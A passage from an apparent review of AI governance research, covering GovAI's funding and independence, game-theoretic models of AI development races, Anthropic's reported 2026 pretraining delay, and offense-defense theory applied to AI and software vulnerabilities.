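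The funding could reinforce this. GovAI's donors in 2025 included its early funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Longview Philanthropy. A fellow could therefore learn the subject, find a supervisor and get a first job without depending on anyone who rejects the basic premise.

GovAI has also built its first full database of what alumni did next and intends to use it to improve selection. This is sensible, but if GovAI comes to prefer applicants who resemble the alumni who stayed in the field, it will admit fewer people who would have learned the arguments, found them weak and left.

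GovAI describes the Washington fellowship as committed to intellectual diversity and bipartisanship, and it lets fellows choose their own topics. Its alumni have worked at the conservative Heritage Foundation and at the Tony Blair Institute. This is good evidence of political variety, but it does not fully resolve the worry about shared assumptions, because Republicans and Democrats can agree that AI will transform the world.

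People inside the network have disagreed about important things. At Oxford, Ding argued against the belief that China was winning an AI arms race, and he now sits on GovAI's board. Garfinkel said that many researchers had moved away from the picture of risk in *Superintelligence*, and he went on to run GovAI. Members could evidently change their minds about how AI might be dangerous without losing their place. There is less evidence about what happened to people who decided that AI was not especially dangerous.

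Every field selects for people who think its subject is important. Few people who consider climate change trivial apply to climate institutes. This bias is worse when a field is small and a few funders support most of it, as in AI governance around 2018. It should ease as more scholars study AI from ordinary university departments. Most contributors to the APSA report would have been interested in elections or labour markets without a fellowship from an existential-risk donor.

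### What scholars give up when they leave universities

Tenure protects scholars who reach unpopular conclusions. Researchers at think tanks or companies usually have no equivalent, and a professor who leaves may find it difficult to return. Advising officials can also produce few publications, so a young scholar who spends three years on confidential advice may have little to show a hiring committee, even if the work helped several governments. Some political scientists think such work should not count towards promotion at all.

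Joining the field also had benefits. Wiblin recalled that in 2018 Dafoe had told people the field would grow enormously and be good for their careers, and in the later interview both men thought this had turned out well for those who joined early. Dafoe still encourages people to join as soon as they can. His advice may be right, but the move worked for him, and people who left academia and then struggled are less likely to be interviewed.

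The loss of independence is harder to measure. Dafoe joined DeepMind partly to support leaders he admired. Working there gives him influence but makes him unlikely to criticize them publicly. Outsiders cannot easily check what he advises or whether the company listens. DeepMind's 2025 safety paper set structural risks aside, so people outside the company still need to work on the risks Dafoe was best known for describing.

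GovAI is somewhere in between. It advises AI companies on their safety frameworks, and some of its alumni work for those companies, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with them. But in 2025 its researchers published concerns about policies that let a company weaken its protections because a competitor has released a similar model. Assessing such policies would be hard without knowing how companies make these decisions, which is the usual argument for staying close to industry.

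Some scholars have avoided the choice. Zhang teaches at Syracuse and remains a GovAI affiliate, and Ding teaches at George Washington University while serving on GovAI's board. Both can influence the group and use its contacts without relying on it for their main job.

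## Do competing developers cut corners on safety? Formal models of AI races

The international relations scholar Robert Trager has co-written several mathematical models of races to build dangerous technology. They address the structural argument's central claim that competition makes developers less careful. If developers would take the same precautions without rivals, restraining competition would do little to improve safety.

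Trager and his co-authors built on the Future of Humanity Institute's 2013 model, which the journal AI & Society published in 2016. Dafoe had cited the model in his 2018 agenda.

### The 2013 model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses its safety level. Being careful slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not, the result is a disaster for everyone.

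| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| *c* | A team's capability, drawn at random with every value equally likely | 0 to *µ* |
| *µ* | The highest possible capability; when it is large, skill matters more than skimping on safety | Above 0 |
| *s* | The safety level a team chooses | 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| *e* | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success | 0 to 1 |
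| *Δ* | The gap in capability between the best team and the second best | 0 to *µ* |

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

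Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, their enmity is 0.8, and one leads by 0.2. If both took full precautions, the leader would win and get 1, and the laggard would get 0.2. But the laggard could cut its safety level to just under 0.8, win, and get almost 0.8. The leader would then cut its precautions to retake the lead, the laggard would cut again, and so on.

This stops when the leader's safety level has fallen to 0.25. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety level below 0.05, so winning would be worth less than 0.05 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 × 0.25, which is also 0.05, so the laggard has no reason to cut further. The chance of disaster is now 75 per cent.

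In general, a laggard that trails by *Δ* must drop to a safety level of *s* − *Δ* to catch up with a leader at *s*. Winning would then be worth *s* − *Δ* to the laggard, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These values are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, which gives the leader's safety level whenever the lead is smaller than the enmity. With a wide lead of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25 per cent. With a lead of 0.8 or more, the leader can take full precautions.

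Both teams lose from the narrow race. The leader's expected payoff is 0.25 instead of the 1 it could have had, and the laggard's is 0.05 instead of 0.2. Both would gain from a promise to take full precautions, but the laggard would have a reason to break it. Fearon described this kind of commitment problem as a cause of war, although the model does not include war.

### Enmity, the number of teams and information

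Lower enmity makes the race safer. If enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the leader with the narrow lead raises its safety level from 0.25 to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If *µ* is 2 and enmity is 1, two teams take full precautions, but five teams each choose 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

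The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and *µ* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team has a reason to take risks if it learns that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. In the first row, the race is more dangerous when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, because the winner then takes large risks whenever the top two teams are close, which happens more often than every team being weak. In the second row, where enmity is low and skill counts for little, the race is safer when teams know everyone's capability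 than when they know only their own.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that a team does not know its own capability described AI research in 2013 quite well, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that release their models and publish test scores are now much closer to the last column.

Nobody can measure an enmity of 0.8 or a lead of 0.2, so the percentages only show the direction of each factor's effect. Even the directions depend on the strong assumptions that the highest score always wins, only the winner can cause a disaster, and no team improves during the race. The political scientists who took up the model relaxed all three.

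### What changes when luck matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the teams with two states and let the weaker performer sometimes win. If state 1's capability minus its safety level is *k*<sub>1</sub>, and state 2's is *k*<sub>2</sub>, then

P(state 1 wins) = exp(*mk*<sub>1</sub>) / [exp(*mk*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*mk*<sub>2</sub>)].

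They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if *m* is 5, and 98 per cent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the 2013 model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a given cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of states' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9 and *µ* at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6, so the surprising 2013 result holds for only some races. In less decisive races, evenly matched states gain less from cutting corners, and states that discover a large gap in capability compete less.

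Emery-Xu and colleagues also model harm caused by the loser, since a state can cause an accident while testing a technology that a rival perfects first. Each state then controls only part of the total risk, so it gains less from its own caution. When states know nothing about capabilities and enmity is 1, the safety level each chooses halves if the winner and loser contribute equally to the risk. Including the loser's risk seems closer to AI than the original assumption, because several companies train and use powerful models at the same time.

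#### Evidence from past races

The development of the first atomic bomb illustrates rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their main results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of success. Spending on the project rose to 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944, and spending on safety fell relative to spending on performance. In 1945 the United States tested the first nuclear weapon, although Edward Teller and others still had some fear that it could ignite the atmosphere.

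The risks taken in the Manhattan Project are usually explained partly by fear of a German bomb. But Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note that, according to Daniel Ellsberg, the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. If so, momentum inside the project may explain some of the risks attributed to the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast two Soviet programmes to illustrate how information about a rival's progress affects a race. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but he never backed this up. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States built its own quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. They treat this as a race in which a state wrongly believed it was far behind. Sputnik, by contrast,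 was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead. The United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later.

South Africa is their example of secrecy preventing a race. It had assembled a nuclear weapon by 1979 and five more by 1990, without prompting its rivals to build their own.

These cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and did not measure how careful any government was. The missile case is a particularly weak fit because it was mostly a build-up in numbers, which they distinguish from a race to master a new technology.

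Their article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution used standard tools for modelling war to extend an idea from existential-risk research. They thanked the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and Open Philanthropy for support, and their money came partly from donors who worried about such risks. In this case at least, recruitment and the appeal of a familiar kind of problem together drew scholars to the subject.

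### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models a race in which states learn as it goes on. Each of two states has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level after every period. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better, if it has one. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third level can use the technology without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e*, and a disaster −1.

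The choice between versions is a safety-performance tradeoff, an idea that Emery-Xu and colleagues trace to 2021 work by Trager and others. A safety improvement lets a state get the same performance at less risk, but the state can also use it to increase performance, which Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation.

In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state starts a level ahead, and each use of the most powerful version carries a 22 per cent chance of disaster. In the safest equilibrium, both states wait, and if the trailing state catches up, they use the weaker version. The race then ends in disaster about 4 per cent of the time.

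If safety researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 22 to 16 per cent, both states have reason to use it immediately, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 17 per cent. Even reducing the risk to 5 per cent, the lowest value in the example, would leave the race slightly more dangerous than it was at the start.

This can happen only if the danger was keeping the states from using their most powerful technology. If they would use it anyway, making it safer reduces the risk. Bitter rivals are more likely to use it despite the danger, so safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high.

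Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers may sometimes do better to delay sharing small safety improvements, or to work on a less powerful version that states might use instead. Their example is autonomous weapons, which governments might deploy once they seem safe enough, even though large risks remain. This advice would be hard to follow because a researcher would have to know how much risk a government will tolerate, and the government would have to know the true risk. A researcher who misjudged either could withhold a result that would have prevented an accident.

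### Is a close race more dangerous than an unequal one?

In the 2013 model, when teams know each other's capabilities, a wider lead never makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that it can if enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a reasonable chance of working. They compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those level with the leader can hope to win fairly, but a runner slightly behind may be able to win only by taking a short cut.

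The models differ on this because of two assumptions. First, a reckless laggard never wins in the 2013 model, so its recklessness matters only because it frightens the leader. In the 2022 model, the laggard can use its technology first and cause the disaster itself. Second, capabilities are fixed in the 2013 model. In the 2022 model, a laggard that catches up can get the same performance with less risk, and it has a better chance of reaching the safe version if it waits.

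The later assumptions fit AI better, because companies behind the leader do improve and can release dangerous systems. But these assumptions do not establish which kind of race AI companies are in. That depends on how much a less advanced system can achieve, which probably differs between cyberattacks and automated research, for example.

The disagreement matters for governments that try to slow a rival down. If a wider lead gives the leader room to be careful, holding back the laggard helps. If a wider lead makes a capable rival desperate, holding it back makes the race more dangerous, until it falls so far behind that it gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to manage the gap and think reducing enmity may work better. In all three models, more enmity never makes a race safer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares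 discoveries and the laggard holds back, though whether states would accept such limits is a separate question.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects instead to the idea that racing pays. It sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It then argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the prize and underestimate how much racing provokes others. The second point is a fair criticism of the 2013 model, in which teams choose safety levels only once and so cannot reward a rival's caution later. States and companies watch each other for years and can respond.

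### How people behave in race experiments

Other researchers have modelled AI races as games with many rounds. *To regulate or not* (2019) distinguishes short races from long ones, and in its basic model only the developer that ignores safety bears the risk. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes the same kind of game, in which each developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE in each round. SAFE costs more and is slower. Developers share the market in proportion to their speed, and the first to complete a set number of steps wins a large prize.

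*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how people played a race of this kind. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. They were also more likely to choose it after their opponent had. Their position in the race mattered more than their general willingness to take risks, and their first choice helped predict later ones.

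This partly supports the structural argument, because the same person would behave differently in a different position. It also agrees with the 2013 model's prediction that the laggard in the narrow race chooses 0.05 and the leader 0.25. But the analyses behind these findings were exploratory, so a new experiment should test them. A player who loses a game also risks much less than a company that causes a catastrophe. Companies have lawyers, boards and safety staff, who may make them more careful than a player in a laboratory. But these people may not have that effect if the same pressures affect everyone.

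### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

The Uber engineers who switched off an emergency brake partly because of competitors' cars behaved much as the models predict. The AI company Anthropic appeared to do the opposite in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining (the first major stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft and to improve its alignment.

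*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. He called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as adding that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the 2013 model, a leader with such close rivals would have good reason to cut precautions.

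The delay may have set Anthropic back less than this suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Its model estimates that dangerous capabilities were delayed by a median of two or three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. If the estimate is roughly right, the company gained six weeks to improve security and gave up little progress, a trade that even a highly competitive developer would accept.

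This estimate is about when dangerous capabilities arrive, which isn't quite the same as Anthropic's competitive position. A company that releases a model six weeks late may lose customers even if its research is only days behind. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. But Amodei announced several other measures on the same day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

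Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to the next stage as planned. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing the company's original schedule.

#### Can competition reward safety?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial pressure can drive a race to the bottom, but says a company can also start a "Race to the Top" by showing that responsible practices work. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says other companies almost always become much more interested in those practices afterward.

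If he is right, some precautions help a company win by attracting staff and customers. The models leave this out because in them caution always reduces performance. Job applicants can reward a company for precautions they can see, but they have less chance to reward an expensive security measure that nobody outside the company hears about. The race to the bottom could continue on measures of that kind.

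Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also races to build superintelligence in order to lead by example, which encourages others to race. Amodei acknowledges the tension, saying that the strategy works better for the leading company but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

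Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic with a rough calculation. If a company thinks things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when it leads, and only 60 per cent when a rival does, stopping alone seems likely to make things worse. But every company can believe this about itself. If they all do, they all keep racing, even though each is trying to reduce the risk.

#### A shorter wait alone than together

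Anthropic's waiting period is a more revealing test than the delay. Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. For now, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own as an experiment.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. Lifland similarly estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they do not independently confirm each other.

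If competition limits caution, a company should accept a longer wait when its rivals must wait too, and Anthropic's two figures fit this. Amodei gave the reason in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

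A more ordinary explanation for the short wait may be that Anthropic is trying 14 days first to learn how such a rule works. If so, it should be willing to move towards 60 days on its own once the trial has gone well, whereas if rivals are holding it back, it will stay near 14 until a law binds them too.

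## Does AI favour attackers or defenders? Offense-defense research

The race models treat powerful technology as a prize and mostly leave out what its owner could do with it. States have more to fear from a rival's technology if it makes invasion or sabotage easier than if it makes defence easier. IR scholars study the relative ease of attack and defence, which they call the offense-defense balance.

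Jervis argued in 1978 that war is likelier when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. These two conditions can combine in four ways:

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | The most dangerous case. A state that only wants safety has to arm as an aggressor would. | The security dilemma remains, but states can often protect themselves without threatening others much. |
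| **Preparations look different** | A peaceful state can show its intentions by what it buys, but aggressors still have an advantage. | The safest case. States can buy defences that alarm nobody. |

Technology affects both conditions, so AI could move states from one cell to another. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, two members of the Oxford group, studied the first condition.

### A balance that changes with investment

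Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more, such as whether invasion becomes easier or harder if two neighbours each double their armies. They thought AI made the question urgent because much of its effect would be to give both sides more of what they already had, such as drones or knowledge of software flaws.

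Earlier scholars often described the balance as a single ratio. Sean Lynn-Jones wrote that if a state must spend $3 million to defeat one that spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. That ratio need not hold at other levels of spending, so $6 million may be more or less than a state needs to defeat one that spends $2 million. For example, a wall along a whole border costs twice as much as a wall along half of it but is far more than twice as useful, because an attacker can go round the shorter wall. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the French defence would have done better if both sides had spent twice as much.

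They therefore start with a function. If *A* is the attacker's investment and *D* the defender's, *F*(*A*, *D*) is the success the attacker can expect. Investment can mean money, forces or sacrifice, and success can mean territory taken, the chance of victory or the number of computers broken into. They derive two measures of the balance from this function:

- The ratio-for-success is *D* divided by the smallest *A* that gives the attacker a chosen level of success. A higher value means an easier attack.
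- The success-from-a-ratio is the success the attacker can expect when the defender invests *R* times as much, or *F*(*D*/*R*, *D*).

Both can change as *D* grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it OD-scaling (offensive-then-defensive scaling) when growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

### Invasions

In their model of an invasion, the defender spreads its forces evenly along a front because it does not know where the attacker will strike, while the attacker concentrates at a few points. The attacker needs a local advantage to break through, and only so many soldiers can usefully fight in one place.

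They illustrate the model with ten points, a required advantage of 2 to 1, and a limit of one unit of force at each point. Their formula gives these results when the two armies are the same size:

| Size of each army | Attacking force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

With armies of 2, the attacker puts one unit at each of two points, where the defender has only 0.2. The defender's 0.2 stops 0.4 of the attacking unit, and the other 0.6 gets through at each point. With armies of 5, the defender has half a unit at every point. The attacker needs more than a 2 to 1 advantage to break through, but it can fit at most one unit at any point, so nobody gets through.

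Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that a defender needs a certain number of troops for each stretch of front, and a much more complex model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues in 1991 also predicted OD-scaling. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the 1944 Normandy landings as another example. The Allies used disinformation to spread German troops over many possible landing sites. With much larger armies on both sides, Germany could have defended every likely site better, while the Allies, already crowded on Sword Beach, would have had little room to land more men.

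The Normandy example illustrates the mechanism but does not test it, because there is no way to observe the same invasion with larger armies. The model also depends on surprise. If AI helped a defender see where an attacker was massing, it could help the defence even if the defender's forces stayed the same size.

### Software flaws

A zero-day is a software flaw that the developer and users do not know about. Attackers look for flaws to exploit and defenders look for flaws to fix, so better tools for finding them help both. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a system has *N* flaws, each unit of effort finds one, and the two sides search independently. The attacker gets a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw the defender missed. As long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*, the expected number of zero-days is

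*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

A toy example, not taken from their article, illustrates the pattern. Suppose there are ten flaws, and each side finds each flaw independently with probability *p*. The attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender missed. For any given flaw, the probability that the attacker finds it and the defender misses it is *p*(1 − *p*), so the probability that this happens for at least one of the ten is 1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *p*)]<sup>10</sup>.

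| *p* | Chance of at least one usable flaw | Expected number of usable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 61% | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | about 10% | 0.1 |

The paper's formula gives exactly the numbers in the last column if *N* is 10 and each side's effort is 10*p*. The toy example adds the middle column, which matters to an attacker who needs only one usable flaw. When *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected number of usable flaws falls by almost two-thirds, but the attacker's chance of having at least one falls by only about a third. The defender is no safer when both sides find 90 per cent of the flaws than when both find 10 per cent.

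The number of flaws also makes a large difference. With 1,000 flaws instead of ten, an attacker would almost certainly have a usable one even at *p* = 0.99. Large programs may therefore remain for a long time in the phase that favours attackers. The simple model also leaves out the flaws that developers keep adding as they write new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear.

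#### Whether both sides find the same flaws

The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find. If so, most defensive searching is wasted, and more searching by both sides strongly favours attackers. The best study available to Garfinkel and Dafoe supported his claim about rediscovery, though not conclusively. Garfinkel and Dafoe's own model supports his conclusion at low levels of search effort but not at high ones, because a defender who finds nearly every flaw leaves few for attackers to find.

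They also thought that automated tools might overlap more in the flaws they find than human researchers do, which would help the defender. In the toy example, suppose that for five of the ten flaws, the two sides' tools either both find the flaw or both miss it. The attacker can then find a flaw that the defender missed only among the other five, and the chance of this at *p* = 0.5 falls from 94 to 76 per cent. Since more searching might help attackers at first while more overlap would help defenders, Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

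### Missiles, drones and the limits of the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that OD-scaling, which is not a general law, occurs when three conditions hold: a defender who invests enough can cover every route of attack, fully covering a route stops attacks along it, and investing less leaves gaps that an attacker can use.

Missile defence probably does not meet the first condition. Suppose an interceptor destroys its target 80 per cent of the time, and a missile that gets past hits a ship half the time. If ten missiles face ten interceptors, one missile will hit on average, and if a hundred face a hundred, ten will. The defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors to reverse this trend, but the interceptors would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better, because they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider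 it plausible but far from certain that large enough swarms would eventually favour the defence.

More broadly, Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguished three ways technology can affect the balance: it can create a new kind of conflict, change how an existing kind works, or increase how much each side brings to it. IR scholars had studied the first two much more than the third. Most had also assumed that the balance stayed constant for a given period and set of states, so Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that offense-defense theory might need substantial revision. AI was giving IR scholars a reason to change their theory as well as a new subject to apply it to.

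The article, funded by the European Research Council, appeared in a special issue of the Journal of Strategic Studies that also included an article by Michael Horowitz on autonomous weapons. By 2019 the Oxford group was therefore contributing to mainstream security studies, with some funding from outside the existential-risk network. Four months after the journal article, Garfinkel and Dafoe published *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) on the security website War on the Rocks.

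### Does publishing AI research help attackers?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, applied the concept to knowledge instead of weapons. In February 2019 OpenAI had withheld the largest versions of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers tell a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

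OpenAI's critics also borrowed ideas from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI waited several months. Grover's developers, who designed their model to generate fake news, argued that malicious people could easily build such a model and that defenders needed one to study.

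Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments worked well for software flaws but might not work for AI. They compared how much publication helps each side. Attackers gain little from knowledge they would have discovered anyway or cannot use, so those who gain most are able to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Defenders gain most if they did not already know about the problem and there is an effective remedy that is easy to spread.

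Software usually meets these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Physical locks don't meet them, and when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, he found no simple and fully effective fix except to stop using master keys. Some biological viruses are similar, because publishing how to make one does little to help defenders if nobody can develop a vaccine.

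Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security. They also rejected the common excuse for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same result, because everyone would publish if every researcher reasoned this way. They advised researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

This argument resembles the reasoning about races, but Shevlane and Dafoe limited their analysis to deliberate misuse and explicitly left out structural risks such as military instability. Publishing a result could help defenders and still speed up a race. Their framework also considers only security, so a publication that helps attackers slightly may still be worthwhile for other reasons.

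### Objections from within international relations

IR scholars have argued about offense-defense theory for decades, and many critics doubt that anyone can measure the balance. Glaser and Kaufmann's well-known 1998 reply, *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. The definition is clear, but to calculate the ratio an analyst has to know how large a force would have been enough to win, and a war shows at most whether the force actually used was enough.

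AI makes the problem harder because people use "offense-defense balance" to mean so many things. Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote RAND's study of nuclear war, notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that it can refer to stability, the amount of damage, vulnerability to coercion, or the difficulty of an operation. Even spending is hard to interpret. Some people infer that attackers have the advantage if defenders spend more, but attacks can be expensive too. Lohn thinks it is probably not very useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the aim in either case is to move it further towards defence. That is sensible advice for an engineer, but a government deciding whether to release a technology still needs some idea of which side it will help.

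Another objection is that results depend on skill and organisation at least as much as on equipment. Horowitz noted that Britain invented the aircraft carrier but used it poorly. Rebecca Slayton argued in 2017 that skill and organisation matter in the same way in cyber operations, where much of the attackers' apparent advantage comes from defenders who manage complicated systems badly. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that both sides use their resources sensibly, so their results describe what a competent defender could achieve. Blagden's *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021) includes human factors in the offense-defense balance alongside technology and geography, which makes the concept more realistic but harder to measure in advance.

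The theory also has trouble predicting war. By 1914, machine guns and barbed wire meant that attackers would suffer heavy losses, yet European governments went to war, and many of their generals expected attacks to succeed. Proponents of the theory reply that leaders act on what they believe about the balance. That may be right, but the theory must then explain why leaders misjudge it, and it becomes much less useful for forecasting war from technology.

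Making attack easier may not always increase the danger either. Fearon suggested in a 1997 draft that it could make the outcome of a war harder to predict and so deter cautious leaders. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, which Dafoe and Robert Trager co-wrote, models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage and worst at an intermediate level of offensive advantage, where keeping the peace takes many weapons and the wars that still happen are large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper.

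If that model is right, a technology that helps attackers could leave states worse or better off, depending on where they started. Garfinkel and Dafoe were careful not to draw specific conclusions about war from their results. The claim that AI will make attack easier, and therefore war more likely, needs separate evidence for each part.

### The cyber evidence of 2026

Software provides the best test of the first half, because organisations count flaws, fixes and attacks. In 2019 people could still find flaws that automated tools could not. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

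Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, an article for the French site Clubic, reports that the number of publicly recorded security flaws passed 100,000 by mid-November 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, the security company that supplied the figure, thinks researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives a slightly lower count of 97,664, compared with 48,150 in 2025.

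#### The share that attackers exploit

VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4 per cent. A steady share of a doubled total means roughly twice as many exploited flaws. At that rate, 48,150 flaws would include about 670 exploited ones, and 100,000 would include 1,400.

Google's researchers, who use a much narrower count, also found an increase. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Monthly disclosures doubled between January and August.

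The share of recorded software flaws that attackers exploit is a poor measure of the offense-defense balance. More organisations can now issue official identifiers, which raises the number of recorded flaws even if attackers' activity stays the same. Counts of exploited flaws also miss attacks that nobody has noticed, and they give equal weight to a flaw used once and a flaw used against thousands of hospitals. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, does not calculate this share.

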